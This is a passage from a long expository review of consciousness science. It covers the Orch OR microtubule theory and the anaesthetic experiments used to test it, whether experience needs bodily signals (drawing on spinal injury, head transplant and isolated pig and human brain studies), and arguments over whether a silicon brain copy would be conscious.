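where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational energy needed to separate the two arrangements of mass. Each collapse is supposed to be a moment of experience.

Penrose looked for physics of this kind because he argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no algorithm could produce human understanding. If he is right, an ordinary computer could not emulate a human mind. Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it.

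When more tubulins take part, the gravitational energy is greater and collapse happens sooner. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), Hameroff and Penrose first set the time to collapse, t, at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. Collapse in that time requires about 20 billion tubulins. In 2014 they began to use a ten-millionth of a second, which requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins.

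The main objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for a superposition to last that long. If the two shapes affect a passing water molecule or ion differently, the superposition is lost, which is called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule. It would take about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a neuron that was both firing and not firing, with the same million or so sodium ions both inside and outside its membrane. Brain processes involved in thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer than the microtubule state would last.

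Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed a model other than Orch OR. He assumed that the two positions in the superposition were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. In Orch OR, atomic nuclei move only by about their own width, some ten million times less. Hagan and his colleagues also pointed out that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, when the opposite should happen. After changing the separation and the treatment of electric charge, they calculated that superpositions would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still at least 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds Orch OR needs. To close the gap, they had to suppose that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield the microtubules.

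Other physicists have not settled the matter. Rosa and Faber conclude in *Quantum Models of Mind* that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but also that Tegmark did not rule out every quantum model of the brain. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) gives a theoretical estimate that coherence could last about 10⁻⁶ seconds if the microtubule acts as a cavity that isolates the quantum state.

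A millionth of a second would be long enough for the 2014 version of Orch OR, but that version needs far more tubulin, 10¹⁵ tubulins in all. On Ma and Wang's figures for the whole brain, that is all the tubulin in about ten million neurons, which would have to share one quantum state. Nobody has shown that even two neurons can share one. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported very fast vibrations in microtubules that correlate with firing in other neurons, but ordinary electrical signals could produce such a correlation.

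### Testing microtubules with anaesthetics

If Orch OR is right, anaesthetics should work by disrupting quantum processes in microtubules. In one experiment, energy from light spread further along isolated microtubules than classical calculations predicted, about five times further according to New Scientist (2024). *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.6 with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. The fall is in the direction the theory predicts, but the microtubules were in test tubes, and the distance is shorter than a single pair of tubulin molecules (about 8 nanometres). The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes further laboratory tests, with preregistered predictions, of how long quantum states in microtubules last and how anaesthetics affect them.

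In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight male rats epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules. They then timed how long each rat took under the anaesthetic isoflurane to lose its righting reflex, which turns it over when it is placed on its back. Seven of the eight took longer after the drug, and the average delay was 69 seconds (95% confidence interval 37 to 109). The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

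However, every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the rats may simply have grown tolerant to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could add about 40 seconds, although that estimate was not statistically different from zero. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the delay fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, so 40 seconds of tolerance could explain almost all of the delay. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer by the end of about 70 days of repeated anaesthesia, but their times tended to fall when their sessions were only two days apart, as the treated rats' sessions were. A group given only the solvent on the treated rats' schedule would have been a much better control.

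A 2025 study with 11 or 12 mice in each group, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, found the opposite effect. Two weeks of epothilone D, a stabiliser closely related to the rats' drug, made mice easier to anaesthetise. Half of them lost the righting reflex at an isoflurane concentration of 0.75%, compared with 0.97% for untreated mice. Vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, also made mice easier to anaesthetise, while paclitaxel, another stabiliser, made them slightly more resistant.

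*Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat study, says the mouse results "dramatically confirmed" that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane. The results do support an interaction, but Orch OR's supporters had predicted that stabilising microtubules would delay anaesthesia, and epothilone D did the opposite. The two studies used different species, doses and schedules, so their results may not conflict, but together they are poor support for the theory.

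Neither result requires a quantum explanation. Motor proteins carry mitochondria along microtubules to a neuron's synapses, and Dubey, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity*, studied zebrafish larvae that lacked one of these proteins. The larvae were more sensitive to propofol and etomidate, less sensitive to the sedative dexmedetomidine, and normally sensitive to ketamine. In neurons from normal larvae, propofol and etomidate hindered the movement of mitochondria. A drug that changes microtubules might therefore alter an animal's response to anaesthetics by changing the energy supply to its synapses.

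Wellesley Magazine reports that the laboratory behind the rat study is trying similar experiments in mice and in single-celled organisms, which also stop moving under anaesthetics. Few people think single cells are conscious, so if a microtubule drug changes how one responds to the anaesthetic, that will be evidence about movement rather than consciousness.

Xenon's isotopes are chemically almost identical, but those whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property, were weaker anaesthetics in mice. This finding is harder to explain in ordinary terms. If other laboratories confirm it, a quantum property of the drug affects anaesthesia. The cause could still be a spin-sensitive chemical reaction, which would not require a long-lived quantum state in microtubules. Ma and Wang conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet convincingly explains how its process could survive in the brain, why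 it would feel like anything, and how to test it against ordinary explanations.

### If the spikes stayed the same

All of these experiments measured behaviour, neural activity or what people said. A drug that delays when a rat stops righting itself must have changed the rat's spikes, because muscles contract only when motor neurons fire. Human speech depends on spikes for the same reason. Suppose a researcher altered a volunteer's microtubules, or the electric field around their neurons, without changing when any neuron fired. The volunteer would report no difference even if their experience had changed, as with a perfect artificial replacement for a piece of cortex. They could report the change later only if the alteration had left a trace that affected later spikes.

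So no experiment that relies on reports can detect an effect on experience that bypasses spikes entirely. Such an effect is possible, but believing in one requires a theoretical reason. McFadden and Hameroff do not rely on this possibility alone. Each thinks that the process he favours influences when neurons fire, and researchers can look for that influence. Without it, both would have to explain how people can talk about their experiences at all, because a process that never affected a spike could not be part of why someone says they are in pain.

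## Signals from the body, and brains without one

The brain constantly receives signals about the heartbeat, breathing, digestion and the rest of the body's internal state. Sensing this state is called interoception, and several theorists think experience begins with it. If they are right, a brain without these signals might feel nothing, even if its neurons worked normally.

The claim that experience needs the body's signals is much stronger than the uncontroversial claim that the body shapes experience. Hunger and breathlessness are experiences of the body, and a racing heart can make a dark street feel more threatening. To show that experience needs the body's signals, researchers would have to remove them while keeping the brain healthy, and find that experience stopped.

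### Three routes from the body to the brain

The first route is the spinal cord, which carries signals about touch, pain, temperature and limb position from below the neck, and some signals from the internal organs.

The second is the cranial nerves, which enter the brain without passing through the spinal cord. *The Mind From Within* (Monti and Aglioti, 2026) reviews the signals they carry. The vagus nerve carries signals about the stretching of the lungs and the contents of the gut. It and the glossopharyngeal nerve also carry signals from sensors of blood pressure and blood chemistry. These fibres end in the solitary nucleus, in the lower brainstem, which relays signals to the thalamus and the insula, an area of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain. Other cranial nerves serve the face, mouth, eyes and ears.

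The third route is the blood, which brings the brain oxygen and glucose. Its temperature, hormones and carbon dioxide also affect neurons directly. Most substances in the blood cannot easily enter the brain, but a few small areas lack the barrier that keeps them out, so cells there can detect hormones and poisons.

An injury that blocks one of these routes usually leaves the others working.

### Theories that start from the body

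In 1884, William James gave the best-known early version of the idea that feeling depends on signals from the body, though his theory covered only emotion, not all experience. He argued that people feel sad because they sense their body crying, rather than crying because they feel sad. He thought that a strong emotion without all its bodily feelings would be only a cold judgment.

James also saw how to test it, by finding someone who could feel nothing in or on the body but could still move and think. The nearest case he knew of was a shoemaker's apprentice who had lost all sensation except in one eye and one ear. The boy had shown shame after soiling his bed, and grief when he could no longer taste a favourite dish. James argued that the boy might have shown these emotions without feeling them.

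Antonio Damasio extended the idea from emotion to consciousness in general. In his account, the brain continually maps the state of the body, beginning in the upper brainstem, and the sense of being a self arises from these maps. He also describes an "as-if body loop", in which the brain alters its maps as though the body had changed when it has not. If only the maps matter, something other than a body could drive them. But Damasio has since argued that feeling also depends on unusually close contact between the body's tissues and the nerves that sense them, which would make the body harder to replace.

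The neuroanatomist Bud Craig traced signals about pain, temperature and the organs through the spinal cord and thalamus to the back of the insula. He proposed that the front of the insula combines them into a feeling of the whole self at each moment, and that human awareness depends on this region. Anil Seth applies predictive processing to the same signals. The brain has to keep the body alive, so its most basic predictions are about the body's condition, and he thinks the feeling of being a self consists of these predictions.

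The heart and stomach generate their own rhythms, so they send the brain signals all the time, though people seldom notice them. Catherine Tallon-Baudry proposes that any experience requires a point of view, and that the brain's responses to these signals provide it.

*What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us* (Moro, Scandola and Aglioti, 2022) distinguishes theories in which the body influences thinking from theories in which thinking requires the body. Most of the evidence that supporters of bodily theories cite shows only that the body influences thinking.

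### Heartbeats and faint images

In 2014, Hyeong-Dong Park, Tallon-Baudry and colleagues used MEG to record volunteers' brains while they looked for a striped pattern so faint that they often missed it. The researchers measured the heartbeat-evoked response, the brain activity that follows each heartbeat. Just before the pattern appeared, this response differed between trials in which people then saw it and trials in which they missed it. The difference came from the right parietal lobe and the anterior cingulate cortex. Neither heart rate nor the overall excitability of the cortex explained it.

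Later work on touch showed that a larger heartbeat-evoked response does not always mean that people perceive more. In 2020, Esra Al and colleagues gave volunteers weak electrical pulses to a finger. When the heartbeat-evoked response before a pulse was larger, people were less likely to report the pulse, apparently because they had become more reluctant to say they felt something. They also missed more pulses just after the heart contracted, in this case because they were less sensitive to them.

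A third effect appears in experiments that Monti and Aglioti describe. People found images harder to detect when the images flashed in time with their heartbeat, and the insula responded less to these images. Patients with damage to the front of the insula detected images equally well whether or not the images flashed in time with their heartbeat. They could still see without this influence of the heart on their vision.

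Monti and Aglioti also report links between heartbeat-evoked responses and the sense of self. The responses varied with how much people thought about themselves while their minds wandered, and with how strongly they identified with a virtual body that was touched at the same time as their own. In patients with severe brain injuries, the responses help distinguish a minimally conscious state from a vegetative state.

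All of this evidence is correlational. A patient with a badly damaged cortex will probably respond less to heartbeats and to everything else, so a weak response may be a sign of damage, not a cause of unconsciousness. A change in alertness could alter both the response to the heart and the chance of seeing a faint pattern. Sensors on the head also pick up the heart's own electrical activity, which researchers have to separate from the brain's. Even with better recordings, these volunteers could not show whether consciousness needs signals from the heart, because they all had a beating heart and were conscious whether or not they saw the pattern.

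### When the signals are lost

Several injuries and operations remove part of the traffic between body and brain, but each leaves a good deal of it in place.

| Condition | What is lost | What still reaches the brain |
|---|---|---|
| High spinal cord injury | Sensation and movement below the neck | Signals through the vagus and other cranial nerves, and the blood |
| Locked-in syndrome | Almost all voluntary movement | Hearing, usually sight, signals from the organs, often touch, and the blood |
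| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic control of the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands | Most sensation from the body, and the blood |
| Heart transplant or mechanical heart | Nerve signals from the original heart, or a normal pulse | Signals from the other organs, the skin and the muscles, and the blood |
| Damage to the insula | The main area of cortex that receives signals from the organs | All three routes, as far as the brainstem and thalamus |

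A complete injury high in the spinal cord removes more sensation than any of the others. People with such injuries remain conscious, and even supporters of theories that tie consciousness closely to the body accept this. Jerath and Malani (2026), in *Synchrony in neural and visceral systems*, hold that consciousness is based on rhythms shared by the brain and the organs. They attribute these patients' consciousness to the rhythms that remain in the head and the organs.

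Some patients with spinal cord injuries do feel different. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012) compared 16 healthy people with 30 patients, half with injuries in the neck and half with injuries lower down. On a questionnaire about depersonalisation, the feeling of being detached from one's own body or experiences, the patients scored 41.1 on average and the healthy people 22.8, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Doctors usually suspect a disorder only at scores of 70 or more.

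Only three of the questionnaire's 28 items clearly separated the groups. Patients were more likely to say that parts of their body seemed not to belong to them, that they had to touch themselves to be sure they had a body, and that they had lost sensations such as hunger, so that eating felt automatic. Someone might agree with the first of these just because their legs are numb. Researchers who compare 28 items one by one can also expect one or two to differ by chance.

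People with neck injuries scored higher on the three items than people who had lost feeling only in their legs and lower trunk, but the two groups' total scores did not differ significantly. If experience faded as the brain lost contact with the body, the people with neck injuries should have been much worse off. Lenggenhager and colleagues also found that patients were about as likely as healthy people to feel that a rubber hand was their own when an experimenter stroked it in time with their real, hidden hand.

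The findings on emotion are mixed. In 1966, George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries, who told him that their fear and anger had weakened, especially if the injury was high on the spine. They often described acting angry without feeling the heat of anger. James's theory would predict this. But when Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues repeated the comparison in 1988, many patients said their emotions were as intense as before their injury, or more intense.

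More recent studies disagree in smaller ways. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss one by Pistoia and colleagues, in which patients with complete injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening or angry scenes. In an earlier study by Montoya and Schandry, patients reported weaker emotions than healthy people and were worse at sensing their heartbeat.

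Even a consistent difference would be hard to interpret. Lucci and colleagues point out that many patients have depression, anxiety or chronic pain, each of which can change emotions regardless of the missing signals. A sudden injury also changes a person's whole life. The researchers suggest comparing these patients with people who have suffered another serious loss, such as the removal of a breast or the prostate.

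Spinal injuries leave the vagus nerve intact, so its signals may be enough to keep people conscious. In the 1960s, Abe Guz and colleagues in London injected local anaesthetic around the vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves on both sides of the neck in a few volunteers. The volunteers stayed awake and could hold their breath for longer because they felt less urge to breathe, but they still had intact spinal cords. People can therefore be conscious without most of the signals from the spinal cord, or without most of those from the vagus, but neither case shows that they could be conscious without both.

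### Paralysis, and bodies that stop reacting

Patients with locked-in syndrome mostly lose output from the brain to the body, so the two are less separated than they appear. Maciejewicz (2022), in *Neuroscience of consciousness in the locked‐in syndrome*, describes the usual cause as damage to the front of the pons, which cuts the fibres that control the limbs, face and speech. Patients can typically still blink and move their eyes up and down, which they use to communicate. They can think and hear, and some feel touch and pain. The main pathways for sensation run further back in the brainstem, so a stroke at the front may not damage them.

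These patients show that experience does not need the ability to act on the world, at least in someone who once had that ability. They do not show that experience can continue without information from the body.

The most severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, come closer to blocking signals both to and from the brain. A few patients lose so many reflexes that they appear brain-dead, although their EEG shows that the cortex is active. Patients with less severe forms can describe their experiences, and in 2005 Valérie Cochen and colleagues reported that almost a third of 139 patients in intensive care had vivid dreams, hallucinations or similar disturbances. Losing much of the usual input seems to have changed these patients' experiences without ending them. However, the illness rarely blocks every sensory nerve,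 and being in intensive care may itself have caused some of the hallucinations.

In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that regulate heart rate, sweating and blood pressure slowly degenerate. When these patients are frightened, their hearts do not race and their hands do not sweat, so the brain has fewer bodily changes to sense. Hugo Critchley and colleagues found that patients had slightly blunted emotions. In a later study by the same group, patients did about as well as healthy people on tests of social understanding and motivation. Patients often faint when they stand up, because their blood pressure falls and their brains get too little oxygen. The disease therefore interrupts consciousness by reducing the brain's blood supply, not by removing the bodily side of fear.

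### Hearts without a pulse

Surgeons cut the nerves to the heart during a transplant, so the new heart at first has no nerve connection to the brain. Patients still wake up, but pressure sensors in their arteries continue to respond to every heartbeat.

Some mechanical heart pumps weaken or remove the pulse. Albert, Spielmann and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Disturbance in Bodily Experience After Ventricular Assist Device Implantation*, followed 140 people in Germany who had a pump implanted to help a failing heart. Soon after the operation, about two thirds reported at least some disturbance in how they experienced their body. For example, the pump felt strange, or they did not quite feel like themselves.

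This may have little to do with the pulse, which Albert and colleagues did not study. The patients had just had a major operation and had to carry batteries connected to the pump by a cable through the skin. Two or three sessions with a psychologist did not significantly help the group as a whole. But patients who had felt disturbed at the start improved more over the following year if they saw the psychologist than if they received ordinary care. The sessions could not have changed the pulse, so part of the disturbance probably came from the patients' attitude to the device.

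In a more radical operation in Houston in 2011, surgeons removed the heart of a dying man, Craig Lewis, and put in two pumps that moved his blood in a continuous stream. He had no heartbeat or pulse, but he woke up, talked to his family, and lived for several weeks. People evidently do not need a response to each heartbeat to be conscious. Tallon-Baudry could reply that Lewis's stomach still supplied a rhythm. People who have had their whole stomach removed are also conscious, but they still have a rhythm from the heart. Her theory is consistent with both cases only if a rhythm from either organ is enough.

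### Losing the insula

If Craig is right about the insula, people who lose it on both sides should lose awareness, or at least their feelings. In 2013, Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel described a man who had lost both insulae to a brain infection. He still felt pain, pleasure and a normal range of emotions. They concluded that the insula elaborates feelings that arise in the brainstem. The case is strong evidence that feelings do not need the insula, but it does not show that the brainstem produces them, because much of his cortex survived.

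Another patient's case suggests how feelings from the body can survive such an injury. In 2009, Sahib Khalsa and colleagues studied a man whose insula and anterior cingulate cortex were damaged on both sides. When they gave him a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder, he noticed his heart racing much as healthy people did. After they numbed the skin of his chest, he could no longer feel it, though healthy volunteers with numbed skin still could. He had apparently been feeling his heart knock against his chest wall. Healthy people can use either that signal or one from inside the body, so blocking one of them makes little difference.

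### Brains separated from their bodies

The patients described so far all kept some nerve connections with the trunk. To cut all of these connections while keeping the brain alive, a surgeon has to separate the head or the brain from the body and supply it with blood.

In 1970, the surgeon Robert White and colleagues in Cleveland transplanted the heads of rhesus monkeys onto other monkeys' bodies. They joined the blood vessels but could not join the nerves, so the brain received no signals from its new body through the spinal cord or the vagus nerve. When the anaesthetic wore off, the monkeys followed people with their eyes, chewed food and tried to bite. They lived for a day and a half at most.

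This is the best evidence that a brain can be awake without nerve signals from the trunk. The monkeys could have behaved this way without feeling anything, but few people would doubt that an intact monkey was conscious if it did the same. The monkeys still had parts of a body, though. They had eyes, ears, a tongue and a face, and another animal's heart, lungs, liver and glands controlled the composition of their blood.

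Isolated brains have even less input from the body. White's group had earlier kept monkey brains alive outside the skull, and others had done something similar with dogs. *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* (Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues, 2023) reports that electrical activity in these brains was generally very weak. Researchers also study whole guinea pig brains in a dish. For *Characterizing the Input-Output Function of the Olfactory-Limbic Pathway in the Guinea Pig*, the team removed the brain under anaesthesia, pumped an oxygenated salt solution through its arteries and gradually warmed it to 32°C. The neurons still responded to electrical stimulation, which shows that signals can travel through a brain without a body, but not that the brain is awake.

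### Pig brains hours after death

The most famous isolated brains came from pigs at a slaughterhouse. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) connected them to BrainEx, a system of pumps and filters, four hours after the pigs died. For six hours, the system pumped a blood substitute through each brain at body temperature, in pulses like a heartbeat. The fluid contained haemoglobin to carry oxygen, but no blood cells.

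Brains that received a simpler fluid swelled and fell apart. In those that received the full mixture, the cells kept their structure and used oxygen and glucose. The blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and glial cells reacted to signs of infection. Neurons in slices of the tissue still showed synaptic activity. But electrodes on the surface of the cortex detected no organised activity across the brain.

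Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* explains that the fluid contained drugs that block neural activity, partly because firing can damage neurons that are short of energy. The neurons worked once the researchers had washed the fluid out of the tissue. The team didn't try the experiment on a whole brain without the blockers, so the silence may have been due to the drugs, to damage during the four hours without blood, or to both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a brain needs its body to become active.

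### Living pig brains on a separate blood supply

Shariff and colleagues avoided the damage by starting with living, anaesthetised pigs. They clamped the large arteries so that a pump supplied the head while the rest of the body received almost no blood. A computer made the pump copy the shape and timing of the pulse they had recorded from each pig's heart. An artificial lung added oxygen, and the researchers monitored the blood's acidity, salts and glucose.

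The reported experiments used two pigs and lasted up to five hours each. Electrodes on and inside the brain recorded almost the same activity after four hours on the pump as before. The brain tissue looked normal under a microscope afterwards. So a machine can replace the heart and lungs in sustaining the brain's electrical activity for several hours.

The brain was still connected to the body's nerves, however. The surgeons separated the blood vessels but did not report cutting the spinal cord or the vagus nerve. As the organs below the clamps ran out of oxygen, their signals probably became abnormal and then faded, but nobody recorded them. The pump also sent a pulse through the neck arteries, where the pressure sensors that signal each beat to the brainstem may still have been working.

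It is also unclear whether the pigs experienced anything. They were under general anaesthesia throughout, and during the recordings they received a sedative, a muscle relaxant and ketamine, under which people often dream. Shariff and colleagues say that the recordings closely resembled those from awake humans. But so did recordings from anaesthetised pigs whose hearts were still supplying their brains. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that the pigs were conscious, because these recordings are a poor way to tell wakefulness from anaesthesia. Measuring the brain's response to a magnetic pulse would have been more informative.

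### Donated human brains

Bexorg, a company that grew out of the 2019 pig experiment, now uses BrainEx to test drugs on the brains of dead human donors. Prada (2026), in *Why This Biotech Company Is Keeping Bodiless Human Brains Alive*, reports that the company has studied more than 700 brains, each for about 24 hours. Lledo, in *Neither alive nor dead*, describes how an artificial lung and kidney do the work of the missing organs. The company hopes to extend the 24 hours to two weeks.

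These brains are the nearest thing to a human brain without a body, but Bexorg makes sure they are not awake. Lledo and Prada say an anaesthetic suppresses the brains' electrical activity. Bexorg says its fluid prevents all neuronal firing, as EEG recordings have confirmed, and that the brains are therefore "not thinking or feeling". That is very likely true if no neurons are firing, since experience seems to stop after much smaller disturbances. But the company had not published a paper on its human brains when Futurism's *Dead or Alive?* reported on them in 2026, so other scientists could not yet examine the recordings.

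Keeping the brains silent is a sensible precaution, but it means we cannot use them to learn whether experience needs a body. An isolated human brain that felt nothing under an anaesthetic would probably have felt nothing under the same anaesthetic while it was still in the body.

### What a machine could replace

The body has to keep the brain at the right temperature, supply it with oxygen, fuel and a suitable balance of salts, and remove carbon dioxide and other waste. Machines can take over these jobs, as they do every day in heart surgery. But the patient's own liver, kidneys and glands usually help, and Shariff and colleagues had to add up to 1.6 litres of donor blood in four hours to make up for losses. Keeping an isolated brain healthy for months would probably also require many of the hormones the body normally adjusts hour by hour. All of these seem to be enabling conditions, like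 the heartbeat.

It is harder to tell whether experience needs nerve signals from the body. People have stayed conscious without most of the signals from the spinal cord, those from the vagus, a heartbeat or a stomach. But these were different people, and each loss left something that could have made up for it. The monkeys with transplanted heads lost more than any patient and seemed to be awake, so experience probably doesn't need signals from the trunk either, at least for a day or so. Signals from the face, eyes and ears may have sustained the monkeys' experience, and nobody has tested an awake brain without them.

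Experiences of the body do not always need the body, as pain in a missing foot shows. In 2000, Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman born without forearms or legs who had vividly felt them for as long as she could remember. So the brain can produce the feeling of a limb that has never sent it a signal, though her feeling may have come partly from watching other people move.

Damasio and Seth can accept all of this by replying that a brain that loses its body may keep its maps of the body, or its guesses about it, and that these sustain experience for as long as they last. That is reasonable, but it turns their view into a theory of brain processes. The body would then matter as the usual source of the signals, and an artificial source might also work. Cochlear implants already replace one such source for hearing.

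All the patients, pigs and monkeys in these studies had grown up with bodies, and their brains had developed while receiving constant signals from the heart, gut and skin. The studies therefore cannot show whether a brain could do without a body from the start. A brain that had never received such signals might fail to develop normally, or might develop without a sense of self.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by letting an isolated animal brain become active and measuring how complex its responses were, first without any signals from a body and then with artificial ones sent into the stump of the vagus. If the responses were already complex without bodily signals, that would be evidence that experience doesn't need them. However, the brain might be in pain and could not report what it felt, which is a good reason to keep the activity blockers in the fluid.

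## Whether copying the brain's computation would be enough

Every brain in these experiments, including the isolated ones, consisted of living cells. Even if researchers identified every process that human experience needs, they would not know whether a copy of the brain in another material would feel anything, because in every creature known to be conscious, the brain's organisation is found in living tissue. When an anaesthetic disrupts feedback in the cortex and experience stops, nobody can tell whether experience needs only the feedback or needs it to occur between living neurons.

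Building the copy would not answer the question either. A copy that did everything the brain does would say it was conscious whether or not it was. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, thinks that the biological and functionalist camps both overestimate what the evidence shows, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. Others think that arguments can at least make one answer more plausible.

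### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists hold that experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines a system's functional organisation by its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. His principle is that any two systems with the same functional organisation, in enough detail to fix all their behaviour, have the same experiences when they are in corresponding states. He thinks a description of a brain at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

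He argues for the principle by assuming that it is false and drawing out the consequences:

1. If organisation is not enough, there could be a silicon duplicate of a person's brain that has the same organisation but feels nothing. Chalmers calls it Robot.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into Robot gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did, then a second neuron, and so on until none are left. The organisation never changes, so the person's behaviour doesn't either.
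3. The person starts with rich experience and ends with none. Their experience must therefore either vanish suddenly at some step or fade over many steps.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, a single neuron makes the difference between a full field of experience and nothing. Surgeons could switch the experience on and off by swapping that neuron for its chip and back. No known fundamental law contains such a jump.
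5. If it fades, there is someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who watches a basketball game and sees faint pink where he once saw bright red. Joe still says, and apparently believes, that the colours are vivid. He is rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything he feels.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot is probably conscious.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome. The patient realises that they are going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object." Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could support this new belief, because the remaining neurons work exactly as before and nobody thinks the chips produce the belief on their own. This reply works unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain functions.

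A second version of the argument concerns the kind of experience someone has. In it, surgeons install a silicon copy of one brain circuit beside the original, with a switch between them. If the silicon produced an experience of blue where the neurons produce red, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple alternate between red and blue in the patient's experience, but the patient would never notice.

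Chalmers offers both versions as arguments about plausibility, not as proofs.

### Whether the replacements could exist

The argument works only if a chip can do everything a neuron does for the rest of the brain. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* collects reasons to doubt this, many from the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao. For example, nitric oxide carries signals between neurons by diffusing through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some spikes may also protect the neuron that fires them, by preventing a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. A chip with no metabolism would not need this protection, so it would have to imitate the effects of a process it lacks. If the imitation failed, the patient's behaviour would change, and it would no longer be strange for their experience to change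 too.

Chalmers answers that his principle concerns only systems with the same organisation. If silicon cannot reproduce that organisation, the principle is still true but does not apply to silicon. His answer is correct, but it would be of little help to people building an emulation. However, the replacement might not have to be perfect, since a person's own neurons change from day to day and the person carries on much as before. Experiments would be needed to find out how close the replacement must be.

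### Whether fading could go unnoticed

Other critics accept the replacements but deny that Joe's case is absurd. The philosopher Ned Block thinks the argument begs the question. If experience depends on living tissue, removing the tissue will change the experience, but the person may not notice the change. For example, some people with Anton syndrome, who are blind after brain damage, insist that they can see.

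Chalmers replies that these patients do not reason normally, whereas Joe's mind works as well as anyone's. But he judges how well Joe's mind works by its functional organisation, which assumes that organisation is what matters. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) recounts Block's objection that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which could reasonably count as a fault.

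Mogensen offers a way to deny that Robot is conscious without accepting that experience fades or suddenly vanishes. Imagine replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is still a bronze, but at no point does it become a bronze of somebody else. Suppose, similarly, that an experience is a certain pattern of activity in a brain. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the object still counts as a brain, and so whether the experience is still there. On this view, Joe either has the original vivid experience of the game, or has none, or there is no fact about which, but he never has a faint one.

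This only works if the pattern is holistic, meaning that its parts produce no experience by themselves. Otherwise surgeons could replace all the neurons for vision first, leaving Joe with hearing and touch but no sight, and he wouldn't notice the loss. Victor Lamme, who thinks a loop within the visual cortex may be enough for seeing, would probably reject this assumption. Many philosophers also find it hard to believe that there could be no fact about whether someone is conscious. Chalmers's argument therefore makes it hard to deny that Robot is conscious without accepting something implausible, but several people are willing to do that.

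### Simulating a brain and producing experience

One of Searle's objections to conscious computers is that a simulation of a process is usually not the process. A program that simulates digestion cannot digest a pizza, and one that simulates a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. He thought a program that simulated a brain would likewise describe consciousness without producing it.

But some simulations produce the thing they simulate. A simulated calculator really adds, because adding is a computation. The comparison with rain does not show whether experience is more like rain or addition. As Seth says, a simulated brain would be guaranteed to have experience only if computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute.

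Functionalism alone doesn't imply that copying the brain's computation would be enough. Computational functionalists add that the organisation that matters is a computation, which a digital computer could run. Someone could accept functionalism but think that the relevant organisation involves continuous quantities or exact timing. A digital computer can approximate these, but a computation specifies only the order of its steps, and how long each step takes doesn't affect the result.

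In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) defend the computational view by setting conditions on what counts as running a computation. A machine's states must follow the computation's rules for every possible input, not only the inputs that actually occur. The states must also be real causal differences within the machine, not groupings chosen by an observer. A machine doesn't qualify merely because an observer can interpret its states as those of a brain, since an ingenious enough observer could interpret almost anything that way.

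Kanai and Ma also require the right internal mechanisms. A table listing the correct response to every possible history of inputs would behave exactly like a person, but nothing inside it would resemble perception or memory. Although they don't claim that every brain simulation would be conscious, they conclude that anyone who says a particular simulation isn't conscious has to identify something it lacks that matters for consciousness. Biological naturalists and supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) each try to do so.

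### Metabolism and life

Seth's "biological naturalism" is the view that only living systems can be conscious, though some may not be. He starts from his theory that the brain's most basic predictions are about the body, and adds that staying alive also takes work within each cell. Every neuron continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains its own boundary, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Neither a computer nor a car factory makes itself in this way.

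Seth connects perception and metabolism through the free energy principle, a mathematical account in which organisms stay alive by reducing a quantity that also measures errors in their predictions. If that is right, the two are continuous, and the process that produces experience can't be separated from the material that runs it. Engineers deliberately separate software from hardware in computers so that the same program can run on different machines.

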